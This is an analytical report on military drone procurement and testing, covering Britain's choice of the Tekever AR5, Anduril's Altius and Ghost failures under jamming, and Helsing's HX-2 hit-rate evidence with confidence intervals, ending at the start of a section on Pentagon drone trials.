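On 31 July 2025 the ministry invited bids for a replacement, called Project Corvus. It wanted a drone that could keep watch for 24 hours, navigate without satellites and survive better in contested airspace. These requirements addressed threats that Watchkeeper's key requirements had left out, including the satellite jamming that had made guided weapons inaccurate in Ukraine.

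On 25 July 2026 the Ministry of Defence chose the AR5, made by the Portuguese company Tekever, as it announced in *Fleet of spy drones to equip British soldiers and back jobs*. Jennings's *UK selects Tekever AR5 as Watchkeeper replacement* gives the year as 2025, which must be a misprint because bidding had not opened by then. The ministry awarded the contract, worth up to £400 million over ten years, on 16 September 2026. It starts with six aircraft and rises to as many as 24 by 2029.

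Tollast had objected to this kind of purchase a year earlier. He agreed that the Army urgently needed to find targets more than 50 kilometres behind the front, partly because Britain lacks America's surveillance satellites. But he thought only a medium-altitude, long-endurance drone could realistically stay up for 24 hours, and that it would be as vulnerable as Watchkeeper. He suggested satellites, high-altitude balloons or tethered airships carrying sensors instead.

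The AR5 does not fit his prediction exactly. It weighs at most 180 kilograms, well below NATO's 600-kilogram threshold for the class he had in mind, and each aircraft can stay up for 20 hours, so continuous watch requires more than one. But it resembles Watchkeeper in the ways that matter most to an air defence crew. Its ceiling of 15,000 feet is almost the same, and it cruises at only about 100 kilometres an hour.

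Tollast accepted that an army can use a vulnerable drone if it is cheap enough to lose. He cited Ukrainian assessments that put the limit for a surveillance drone at about $200,000. The British contract cost roughly $22 million per aircraft, including years of support. Even if the aircraft itself accounted for only a tenth of that, it cost about 11 times the Ukrainian limit.

The ministry says the AR5 has already worked in Ukraine, the war that made Watchkeeper look obsolete. In July the Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, called it "proven in Ukraine". In September the Ministry of Defence's *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield* (2026) stated only that Ukraine had used the drone against Russia, while Tekever's managing director called it "proven on the battlefield". Use in Ukraine is better evidence than Watchkeeper had, but neither announcement gives the number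 of flights, the losses or the distance from Russian air defences. The distance matters because a drone that might survive for months looking sideways from well behind the front may not last that long if it flies across.

Whether 24 aircraft are enough depends on the loss rate. A fleet of *N* aircraft that loses a fraction *p* on each flight can make about *N*/*p* flights in total. Miller writes that some reconnaissance drones in Ukraine began to last only one or two flights. If the Army lost an AR5 on every second flight, 24 of them would provide 48 flights, or 24 days of continuous watch at two flights a day. With one loss in 200 flights, the same fleet would last more than six years at that pace. Neither the ministry nor Tekever appears to have published the loss rate.

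When Healey retired Watchkeeper, he told the Commons that drone technology now had a life cycle of two to three months, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence Programmes Developments Debate* (2024). By that standard, Tekever's AR5 could be out of date long before its ten-year contract ends. The tender therefore required a drone that the Army could easily upgrade, and Tekever has promised continuous improvements. Britain is also spending £16 million on more than 1,025 small drones, or about £15,600 each. The Army can afford to lose these, but they are meant for soldiers at the front and cannot replace a drone that searches far behind it.

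## Anduril's Altius and Ghost drones in Ukraine

Like Tekever, the American company Anduril sells its drones partly on their record in Ukraine. Palmer Luckey founded it in 2017. Anduril uses investors' money to develop weapons before any armed service has ordered them, then looks for buyers, so it does much of the early testing itself.

Russian jamming in Ukraine defeated at least the early versions of two Anduril drones, Ghost and Altius. Ghost is a small reconnaissance helicopter. Altius is a winged drone, and some versions are loitering munitions, which search for a target and destroy themselves in striking it. Later crashes in Florida and Germany happened without any reported enemy action, but Anduril's critics and defenders have often failed to distinguish them from the failures caused by jamming.

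### What the drones could do alone

Sacra, an investment research site, describes the Ghost 4 as an autonomous drone that soldiers can assemble in three minutes and that flies silently for an hour. Anduril also sells Lattice, software that can recognise objects and alert an operator to a possible threat.

Altius came from Area-I, a startup that Anduril bought in 2021. It fits in a six-inch tube, so a crew can launch it from the ground, a ship or an aircraft. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front* gives the specifications of the two armed versions. The 600M carries up to 3 kilograms and can fly for four hours, with a range of 440 kilometres. An operator can steer it from a ground station, or it can follow a programmed route. The 700M carries a 15-kilogram warhead and can fly for 75 minutes, with a range of 160 kilometres.

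If a jammer blocks satellite navigation, a drone on a programmed route can estimate its position from its speed and heading. A one-degree heading error would put the drone 1.7 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres, unless a camera or another sensor corrected the error. Anduril does not appear to have published how the first Altius drones in Ukraine navigated without satellites.

### Jamming and terrain

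Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war that began in 2022, according to the November 2025 Reuters article *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated the soldiers using it. One source with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite jamming could disrupt flight plans.

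In the Kyiv Independent's *‘Battle-tested in Ukraine’*, from late 2024, James Acuna, a former CIA officer who advises on drones from Estonia, called Ghost "an absolute failure". None of the five Ukrainian drone pilots and builders the newspaper interviewed had seen an Anduril product at the front. That proves little, since five people could easily miss a few dozen aircraft along such a long front.

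The first 100 or so Altius drones followed in 2023, paid for by the US government. One user was the SBU, Ukraine's security service, which strikes valuable Russian targets with drones. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported that the SBU stopped using Altius in 2024. TurDef's *Ukrainian Security Service SBU Halts Altius UAVs' Operation* summarises the reason as repeated lost connections and missed targets under jamming.

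Jamming may not have been the only cause. Militarnyi's summary of the same report also mentions frequent malfunctions. WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech*, a 2026 investigation based on interviews with 37 current and former workers, found that parts such as the Altius wing sometimes came off the assembly line misaligned. A misaligned wing can make a drone miss its target even without jamming. Anduril declined to answer WIRED's detailed questions and said that some of the claims were inaccurate or misleading. The SBU has not published how many drones it launched or how many it lost to each cause, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

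### Crashes without an enemy

The US Air Force tested Altius at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 2025, more than two years after the first of these drones went to Ukraine. An aircraft released one drone to test whether it could fly and carry out surveillance, but the drone fell 8,000 feet to the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters learned of both crashes from an Air Force test summary. Neither the Air Force nor Anduril appears to have published a cause, and no account mentions jamming.

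Anduril delivered Ghost X, a redesigned successor to Ghost, to Ukraine in December 2023, and the US Army selected it for its infantry companies in September 2024. In January 2025 a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. Anduril traced the crash to a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. An Army spokesman said that the drone had performed strongly in cold, in heat and at high altitude, but that units wanted better power management in extreme cold.

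An engineering fault caused the Hohenfels crash, and the Eglin crashes look like the same kind of failure. These crashes do not show whether Ghost X or the current Altius can withstand jamming, and a good flight record in Germany or Florida would not show it either.

### The defence of testing to failure

Anduril answered the November 2025 reports in a long blog post. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the post's central admission, "we do fail … a lot". The company said that more than 200 engineers carry out thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that they push the machines until something breaks so they can find out what to change. It said reporters had picked a handful of bad days from this record and presented them as a pattern. It also argued that traditional programmes that avoid embarrassing failures learn more slowly and deliver too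 late.

The post gives examples of quick repairs. During an Altius trial, checks at another site found a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers stopped the demonstration and corrected the fault, and Altius flew successfully two days later. After the Ghost X crash, soldiers flew the drone again in the same exercise. The company also said 13 Army units had flown Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours in a year, and that one brigade had flown nearly 400 sorties.

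Anduril acknowledged that Altius and Ghost struggled early in Ukraine, but said that jamming had cut many drones' hit rates to only 10 to 15 percent. It did not specify whether those rates count failed launches as attempts. Its engineers then worked beside Ukrainian units, sent out software updates and redesigned Ghost. The company says the resulting Ghost X met new standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic warfare tests. In March 2025, Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey said Altius had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets".

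Others in the technology industry support Anduril. Hart, in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, argues that an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield, and that testing to failure helped the United States outpace the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Hart has ties to the industry, as her co-author on a book about it is the technology chief of Palantir, another military software company. But the principle is sound, and GAO spent decades criticising the Pentagon for buying drones before testing them hard enough.

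The same argument arose at sea. In May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice shut down to idle during a Navy exercise, and crews had to tow boats to shore, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. In TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ "We Fail a Lot" hit piece* (2025), Luckey objects that a boat that stops after a faulty command has done the right thing. That is fair when no other boats are nearby. Two months later, in a test of other companies' boats off California, a Saronic boat and a BlackSea boat collided when one stalled and the other hit it and vaulted over its deck. Jeans, who reported the collision for Reuters in August 2025, also described an earlier test in which a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A source blamed both accidents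 on software failures and human error. The Pentagon's innovation unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software for some of the boats. It was useful to find these faults in tests, with no enemy present, provided that the Navy now tests what moving boats do when one of them stops.

### What would show that a failure was useful

Anduril's defence is most convincing for the Ghost X rotor, where engineers found a cause, changed the part and returned the drone to the same soldiers. It is less convincing for Eglin, because the launch-tube fault does not obviously explain why two drones crashed.

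One successful flight is also weak evidence of a repair. If a fault brings down one flight in ten, the next flight has a 90 percent chance of succeeding even without a repair. As with SWORDS, only a long run without the fault would restore confidence. In this example, it would take 29 flights in a row to be 95 percent sure that the fault had become rarer. Anduril may well have flown that many, but it has not published the count.

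An Anduril spokeswoman told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results, and Reuters could not find out how many flights had failed. If the two Eglin drones were the only losses, the rate would be one per 1,000 hours, better than Watchkeeper's. But hours are a poor measure for a weapon that may fail as it leaves the tube. At four hours a flight, 2,000 hours is only 500 launches. Publishing the number of launches and failures for each version, with the causes, would address most of the criticism, especially if the same faults were becoming rarer.

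Engineers also need time to learn from a failure before the next test. A former worker told WIRED that the team was under such pressure to test Altius constantly that it sometimes flew the drone again before anyone had processed the data from the previous flight. This was one person's account of one period, and others at the factory described ordinary growing pains. If it happened often, Anduril learned very little from some of its many tests.

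A fix for jamming is harder to verify than a new rotor because the enemy can change the jammer. Anduril says Ghost X passed government electronic warfare tests. That is the right kind of evidence, but the company has not said what the testers transmitted or whether they were allowed to adapt. It also says the brigade with Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively against the opposing force" than units without it, but does not define effectiveness or say whether the opposing force jammed the drone. Acuna thought Ghost X was fine when it reached Ukraine but said it later started failing. He did not explain why, and Russian adaptation, wear or bad maintenance could each be the cause.

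Fast repairs matter more against such an enemy. Software can change in days, and Anduril's engineers in Ukraine could send updates directly to units. Changing radios and antennas takes longer. WIRED reported that a different part for Altius, such as a newer radio, sometimes took months to arrive because Anduril was too small a buyer to get priority from suppliers. Ghost X reached Ukraine well over a year after the first Ghosts.

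Finally, a crash does more harm when the maker has told the buyer that the drone is ready than when it is still a prototype nobody relies on. Anduril had called Altius battle-ready and delivered it to two countries before the Eglin tests. The Ukrainian crews of 2023 were trying to hit Russian targets. The company learned from their failures, but each one meant a lost mission for the crew and possibly exposed their launch site.

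The label "battle-tested" also gives a buyer little assurance. Acuna told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine had no standard national test for drones, only informal opinions from whichever unit a company approached. He described agencies that sell foreign firms a three-day visit to a test field, with a unit to evaluate the drone, for €3,800. Anduril's drones did go to the front, but a buyer who reads "battle-tested" in a brochure cannot tell whether a drone was used there or only evaluated on such a visit.

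### Why other buyers went on ordering

The SBU's decision did not bind anyone else, and at least three governments bought more.

| Buyer | Decision | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| SBU, Ukraine | Stopped using Altius in 2024 | Strikes on Russian targets |
| Britain, for a British-led international fund | Ordered about £30 million of Altius drones in March 2025 | Ukrainian Navy in the Black Sea |
| Taiwan | Ordered nearly 300, at an estimated $300 million | Defence against China |
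| United States | Announced a purchase of up to $50 million in November 2025 | Testing, training and support |

The buyers judged different versions of the drone. Euromaidan Press' *Britain procures US-made Altius drones with 440km range for Ukraine* reports that Britain ordered the 600M and the 700M. These probably included two years of changes since the first batch. Conditions at sea also differ from those on land. There are no hills between an operator and a drone over open water, and a ship far from the coast may have fewer jammers around it than a target behind the front. But a camera cannot find landmarks at sea, which makes it harder to navigate without satellites. The British defence ministry said the Ukrainian Navy had "expressed their satisfaction" with the drones. This is the only favourable verdict attributed to a Ukrainian user, and it comes from the government that arranged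 the purchase.

Cost also affects each buyer differently. Taiwan's order works out at about $1 million per drone, which may include more than the aircraft. At that price and a hit rate of 10 to 15 percent, one hit would cost $7 million to $10 million. That could be worthwhile against an air defence radar but not against a truck. The same hit rates allow a rough check of Luckey's claim about destroyed targets. A hundred drones would score 10 to 15 hits, so the average target would have to be worth $13 million to $20 million for the total to reach even $200 million. He may be right if the crews hit mainly radars and missile launchers, if Altius did better than most drones, or if Ukraine had received many more by then. Neither Anduril nor Ukraine has published a list of the targets destroyed.

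Ukraine did not pay for its Altius drones, but they still took up crews and missions that could have gone to other weapons, which Ukraine had in large numbers. Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, said that 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made. The SBU could therefore drop Altius without losing much. In the middle of a war, with cheaper drones available, this was a sensible decision even if Anduril was about to fix the problem.

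The American purchase is weak evidence that Altius works in combat. The Pentagon announced it on the day of the Air Force demonstration, so the officials behind it had presumably decided before anyone could study the crash. The purchase was part of a contract for testing, training and support, and a service can reasonably buy an imperfect drone to learn how to use it. Ghost's addition to the Pentagon's list of cleared drones, which Anduril announced in June 2024, is even weaker evidence of combat performance, because officials draw up that list mainly to vet cybersecurity and the origin of parts.

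Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said in *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) that the Pentagon is not "one monolithic entity" and that its branches behave like separate customers. Albergotti also relays a report that the deputy defence secretary, Stephen Feinberg, had wondered aloud whether Anduril was a real company or only made "toys".

Taiwan's purchase is the hardest to justify on the public evidence. Its army told Reuters that it had received 131 drones in 2025 but declined to discuss their performance. The purchase continued after the Eglin crashes, according to a Taiwanese headline recorded in OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*. Taiwan cannot try the drones against Chinese jamming before a war, and in the first weeks of one it would have little time to get faults fixed in Atlanta. It therefore has more reason than the other buyers to demand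 tests against a capable opposing team before it stores the drones.

The US Army kept testing Altius in 2026. In April, an Apache helicopter in Arizona launched an Altius-700 for the first time. In August, a Black Hawk crew launched several over the Mojave Desert, and Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm of Altius-700* (2026) reports that the drones found targets autonomously, shared data and attacked. This is more autonomy than following a programmed route, and it could make the drones less dependent on an operator. Sharing data also adds radio links between the drones, which an enemy can try to jam. The article relies on Anduril's account and does not mention jamming or an opposing team.

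Militarnyi also reports that the 700M made six direct hits in six missions at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah in 2024, the year the SBU gave up on Altius. With only six missions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the hit rate is 54 to 100 percent, and it applies only to the conditions at Dugway. The US Army planned to use the drone next alongside an armoured unit and was considering it as a long-range weapon for its helicopters. No hit rate appears to be public for the drones that Britain sent to the Black Sea.

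## Helsing's HX-2 drone: results in trials and at the front

The HX-2 is a German loitering munition whose software can finish an attack after a jammer has cut the operator's radio link. Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, unveiled it in December 2024. It weighs 12 kilograms, has a range of up to 100 kilometres and a top speed of about 220 kilometres an hour, and carries a warhead of several kilograms. Crews usually launch it from a catapult. The German government pays for the drones that go to Ukraine.

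In Germany and Lithuania, the HX-2 hit nearly every target. In Ukraine, only a quarter of the drones in one trial took off, according to a German military presentation, and a Ukrainian document lists 5 hits in 14 attempts. Jamming probably explains part of the difference, but some reported problems, such as a faulty catapult, were unrelated to enemy action.

### What the drone does when the link fails

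Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025) describes three functions of Helsing's software. It compares images from a downward-facing camera with stored maps to work out the drone's position without satellites. It uses image recognition to find and classify possible targets. It then tracks the target automatically to steer the drone through the last stretch of its flight, known as terminal guidance.

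Niklas Köhler, a co-founder of Helsing, explained how a mission runs in UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*:

1. Another drone or an observer reports a target, with its coordinates and a description such as "main battle tank".
2. The operator orders the launch, and the HX-2 flies to the area by itself.
3. It searches the area for an object that fits the description.
4. The operator confirms that this object is the right target.
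5. The drone dives at the target without further help, correcting for the wind and for any movement of the target.

The fourth step needs a working link. If a jammer cuts the link earlier, the drone can still reach the area and search it, but it is not permitted to attack. Once the operator has given the order, the drone can complete the strike alone. When Helsing unveiled the drone, Janes reported that it would be able to find and engage targets even with the link broken. According to Odessa Journal, Simon Brünjes, the company's head of sales, later told journalists that Helsing had the technical means for this but wanted a human to stay in control.

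Köhler called the last three seconds decisive, because the drone can correct earlier errors but not a mistake in the final dive. At top speed it covers about 180 metres in that time.

### The figures side by side

The HX-2's best German result comes from a secret comparison at the Munster training area in October 2025. *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* (Kohanets and Frolova) cites press reports that the drone scored 17 hits in 17 launches. The drones carried no live warheads. Helsing (2026) claimed hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, but gave no counts.

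The Lithuanian result comes from Project Flytrap, a US Army exercise in the spring of 2026 mainly about defending against drones. Litnarovych's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* reports 15 successful engagements and two near misses from 17 drones. Helsing's engineers were there. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said users had told him the drone could find and track targets and "fly even under jamming", but he did not describe the jamming.

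The 25 percent launch rate comes from a German defence ministry presentation about front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit. A Bloomberg article, summarised by Kyiv Post, made the figure public in January 2026. The 5 hits in 14 come from a Ukrainian document that the German newspaper Die Welt obtained, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*.

| Trial | Result | 95% interval | Conditions | Origin of the figure |
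|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Britain, Kenya | Close to 100% hits | No counts published | Military test ranges | Helsing |
| Munster, October 2025 | 17 hits in 17 launches | 82–100% | No live warheads | Leaked result |
| Lithuania, spring 2026 | 15 hits from 17 drones | 66–97% | Exercise with some jamming, company engineers present | Press report, confirmed by the company |
| Ukraine, 2025 | About 25% took off | No counts published | Front-line test | German military presentation |
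| Ukraine, reported January 2026 | 5 hits in 14 | 16–61% | Combat | Ukrainian document |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, in which *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 5 in 14, this gives 0.39 ± 0.22, or 16 to 61 percent. For 15 in 17, it gives 66 to 97 percent, so the two ranges do not overlap. Another check is to pool all 31 results and randomly assign the 20 hits and 11 misses to groups of 14 and 17. A difference as large as the observed one would appear less than 1 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

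As with Excalibur, the attempts may not be independent, since one bad batch or jamming in one valley could have spoiled several of the 14 flights. The calculations also cannot identify the cause. The Ukrainian crews flew against a real enemy with different surrounding equipment, and possibly with different software and counting rules.

### When a failed launch counts as a miss

As in the Aquila calculation, the success rate per attempt is the launch rate multiplied by the hit rate of the drones that flew. If 25 percent take off and, as in Lithuania, 88 percent of those hit the target, the crew succeeds in 22 percent of its attempts, but a tester who counts only flights would report 88 percent.

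The 15 hits and two near misses in Lithuania account for all 17 drones. The published reports do not make clear whether every launch worked or the count excludes failed launches.

Militarnyi does not specify whether the 14 Ukrainian cases include failed launches, so the results in the document could reflect either a poor weapon or a good weapon with a poor launcher. If the cases exclude failed launches, and if only a quarter of the drones took off, the crews needed about 56 attempts to get 14 flights and hit the target in 9 percent of those attempts. If the cases include failed launches, the drones that flew hit more often than 5 times in 14. For example, if eight of the nine failures happened at launch, the airborne drones hit 5 times in 6, close to the Lithuanian rate.

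Another account suggests that the launcher was only part of the problem. IMI, a German group that opposes the purchase of attack drones, quotes Die Welt as reporting that about 40 percent of one Ukrainian unit's missions ended in a hit or a near miss. Nearly one drone in five crashed at launch or was lost in flight to jamming or a technical defect, and about 15 percent were shot down or failed because of faulty tracking. Excluding the drones that crashed at launch or were lost to jamming or defects, the success rate would still be only about 50 percent. Both rates count near misses as successes, and by the same measure the HX-2 scored 17 out of 17 in Lithuania.

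A later and much better figure comes from soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade, who told a state-owned broadcaster that about 80 percent of the drones they launched hit their targets. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* attributes the other 20 percent to faulty catapult launches and extreme signal loss, so the figure seems to include failed launches. But those two causes don't cover drones that flew properly and missed, or that the Russians shot down, so the figure looks more like a rough estimate than a record. The higher hit rate could still reflect real improvement since 2025.

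### Four faults and two kinds of test

Sources told Bloomberg that mechanical problems with the catapult caused the failed launches. This is an ordinary engineering fault, like the ones that grounded Hunter. Soldiers testing the drone on a German range could have found it if they had used the same catapults. Inexperienced crews were probably not the whole explanation. According to Die Welt, Helsing employees later went to the front with the unit and prepared through the night, but several drones still crashed straight after launch.

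The presentation also reported missing software. Both the HX-2 and Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, were supposed to have mid-flight guidance, terminal guidance and visual target finding. Summaries of the Bloomberg article differ on what was missing. Kyiv Post reports that the drones lacked all the components for these functions. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* says only that some functions were missing, while The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* limits the problem to some of the drones.

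Without terminal guidance, the HX-2 is a remotely steered drone, and a jammer near the target can defeat it. Poor results from drones delivered without the autonomy software would therefore not show that Helsing's autonomy fails under jamming, and Ukraine could not use a perfect score achieved at Munster with the full software to predict how those drones would perform.

Three people told Bloomberg that jamming near the front cut the drones' links to their operators. Militarnyi's summary of the Ukrainian document also lists unstable video, limited ability to find targets, and a touch control so rigid that operators had to make risky manoeuvres. The video fault could have come from a weak radio or a Russian jammer. Militarnyi writes that Russian air defences had little to do with most of the failures, whereas Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine*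 attributes the low hit rate to Russian jamming. The documents are not public, so the share of failures that Russian forces caused is unknown.

A jammed link can defeat a drone identical to the one in the trial, so testers have to change the trial conditions to find that weakness. To find a missing module or a bad catapult, they have to test drones and launchers picked at random from a batch the factory has already delivered.

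Neither Helsing nor the armies have published which version flew in which trial, and there may have been many versions. Köhler said that the company had destroyed an average of 30 drones a week in tests for about two years, or some 3,000 in all, and used the data to train the software in simulation. He estimated that tuning such a system requires 3,000 to 4,000 test flights, which would take years in the field. Training in simulation lets Helsing improve the software quickly, so two drones with the same name may behave differently. Fiorenza reported in *Ukraine conflict* that the first HX-2s were already in Ukraine in July 2025, when Brünjes expected them to qualify within weeks. Some of the drones that did badly there may therefore have been months older than those at Munster.

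### Helsing's denials and the ministry's distance

Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected several of Bloomberg's findings, including the high failure rate at take-off. It called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" but said it was too early to judge the drone's performance at the front. A Helsing spokesperson quoted in The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders* described the main source of Bloomberg's article as "unapproved and unverified".

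The defence ministry also distanced itself from the presentation. A spokeswoman said that the ministry's leadership had neither reviewed nor approved it, though that does not mean it was wrong. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk) reports that a unit under General Gunter Schneider, the head of the ministry's armed forces department, compiled the presentation on 20 November 2025. This makes it a serious working document, but perhaps an unchecked one. Ukraine declined to comment on classified information.

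The two sides also disagreed about demand. Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders and that Germany would not pay for more until Ukraine showed interest. Helsing answered that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the HX-2 and the unit that had tested it had asked for more than 1,000. The Defense Post reported these as orders, but Helsing called them requests in its statement. Both accounts could be true, since a unit can ask for drones that its government has not decided to order.

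Helsing's later statements are hard to reconcile. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), published on 3 July, quotes the company as saying that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. Two weeks later, in an announcement in sUAS News' *Helsing Expands U.S. Market* (2026), Helsing called the drone "combat-proven" and said that thousands were in successful use at the front. Helsing may have replied to DW some weeks before the article was published, but it had not answered DW's question in late April about the current hit rate, which would have been better support for the "combat-proven" claim.

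In March, a DW reporter watched a crew use the HX-2 near Pokrovsk. On the first attempt, the motor failed to start because of a connection problem with the ground station. The drone took off on the second attempt, but clouds had moved in, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew broke off the flight. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. A sergeant in the unit said that Helsing's HF-1 had also performed badly at first, but that after the company responded to complaints, it now hit more than half its targets in that area. He wanted to keep using the HX-2.

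### Does autonomy defeat jamming?

The broadest evidence in favour comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its paper *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* states that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

The figures come from interviews, not a controlled trial. The study supports them only by reporting that several people in different military organisations and companies agreed they were correct, and some of those companies sell the technology. The study does not give the number of flights or specify whether failed launches count as attempts. It also counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, so a drone that reaches a tank but misses its weak spot may still count.

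The comparison is also imprecise. CSIS writes that autonomy makes success three to four times as likely, but its own figures imply 3.5 to 8 times. Highly skilled pilots already succeed in 30 to 50 percent of missions without it, so autonomy would make them about 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The last-stretch guidance takes over only after the pilot has brought the drone within sight of the target, and interviewees may have counted only the drones that got that far. If half are lost on the way, a 75 percent success rate after the handover becomes about 38 percent of all launches.

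The mechanism is sound, however. According to CSIS, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with small jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, while the software can typically lock on to a target from about a kilometre. The drone therefore no longer needs its operator when it enters the jammed zone, and an HX-2 at top speed crosses 300 metres in five seconds. A jammer would need more than three times the range to break the link before the drone locks on, which would take about 11 times the power under the inverse-square rule. A stronger transmitter is also easier to locate and attack.

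Russia also has large jammers with a much longer range, which can interrupt the link before the operator has confirmed a target. This may be why the commander DW met said that the HX-2, like most drones, was vulnerable to electronic warfare, even though it completes its attack on its own. It would also explain how the 59th Brigade could lose drones when the signal failed.

Helsing reported a "100% strike rate" for the HX-2 in its most recent trial, held in Portugal from 21 September to 14 October 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*). Jammers blocked satellite navigation throughout, including during the final approach, and some of the targets were moving. If the company's account is complete, this is good evidence that the map-matching camera works. It does not show what happens when the control link fails before the operator has confirmed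 the target, and Helsing did not say how many flights it made.

An enemy who cannot jam the drone on the last stretch of its flight can try to deceive its camera. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage. CSIS says AI can see through some of these, but also lists them among the main obstacles to target recognition and says engineers must keep retraining the software as the tricks change. If neither the drone nor its operator can distinguish a real tank from two decoys beside it, an 80 percent hit rate falls to 27 percent against the real tank. The HX-2 crew told DW that the drone cannot detect whether a target has already been destroyed, so a wreck might also serve as a decoy.

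Köhler acknowledged that the HX-2 would miss if a tank crew noticed it in its final approach, fired smoke grenades and drove on. He hoped that future software would let the drone break off and attack again once the smoke had cleared.

A drone can also be shot down, however autonomous it is. hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026) gives Ukrainian figures for one week in the autumn of 2026. Russia used 7,947 drones of the Lancet and Molniya types that week, and Ukraine stopped 7,225 of them, or 91 percent. If Russia could stop the same share of HX-2s, even perfect terminal guidance would produce only one hit in 11 launches. The HX-2's crew thinks its speed and agility make it harder to shoot down, and no Russian interception rate for it appears to be public.

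### Orders in late 2026

By October 2026, an industry source had told Janes that Ukrainian demand for the HX-2 was growing and that crews had flown thousands of missions with it in a year. The source said the drone could reach targets near Donetsk that Starlink-dependent drones could not. 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* reports a warning from Ukrainian analysts that outsiders can hardly check these claims. Ukraine had plainly not abandoned the drone, but the number of missions does not show how many succeeded.

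Germany went ahead with its own purchase. Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026) reported in January that the members of parliament responsible for defence saw no risk to the plan despite the press reports. In February the German armed forces signed a first contract with Helsing worth €269 million, with options for more than €1 billion, and another with its competitor Stark for the Virtus drone.

Parliament allows the Bundeswehr to buy the drones in series only after they have passed qualification, and firm orders so far cover only the munitions needed for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The Pentagon had ordered 56 Hunter aircraft without any such safeguard. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) adds that the contracts contain termination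 criteria, and that development, testing and preparation for service run partly in parallel. The overlap saves time, but soldiers may again receive a version that differs from the one that passed an earlier test.

In November 2026 the HX-2 passed a trial with live warheads at Meppen in northern Germany. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the trial covered the approach to the target and the warhead's effect, and that the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rate. The published descriptions do not mention jamming, decoys or an opposing team. The Bundeswehr still has time to include all three in the rest of the qualification, but it plans to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania in 2027.

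## The Pentagon's 2026 drone trials and the addition of an opposing team

While Germany was qualifying the HX-2, the Pentagon was choosing much cheaper attack drones by competition. Its Drone Dominance Program is a $1.1 billion plan to hold four trials, called Gauntlets, and buy from the firms that rank highest. Most of the entries are first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies into the target using video from the drone's camera. The first Gauntlet had no jamming, but in the second a Ukrainian company jammed the competitors' drones.

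West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, told the Senate that the Pentagon intended to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. Each phase would bring larger orders, fewer winners and stronger counter-drone measures. The first request to industry, reproduced by BidNet Direct, listed quantities and prices in advance, so firms knew how much winning would be worth. According to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026), orders should grow from 30,000 to 150,000 drones per phase, while the target price falls from $5,000 to about $3,000.

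### Fort Benning, without jamming

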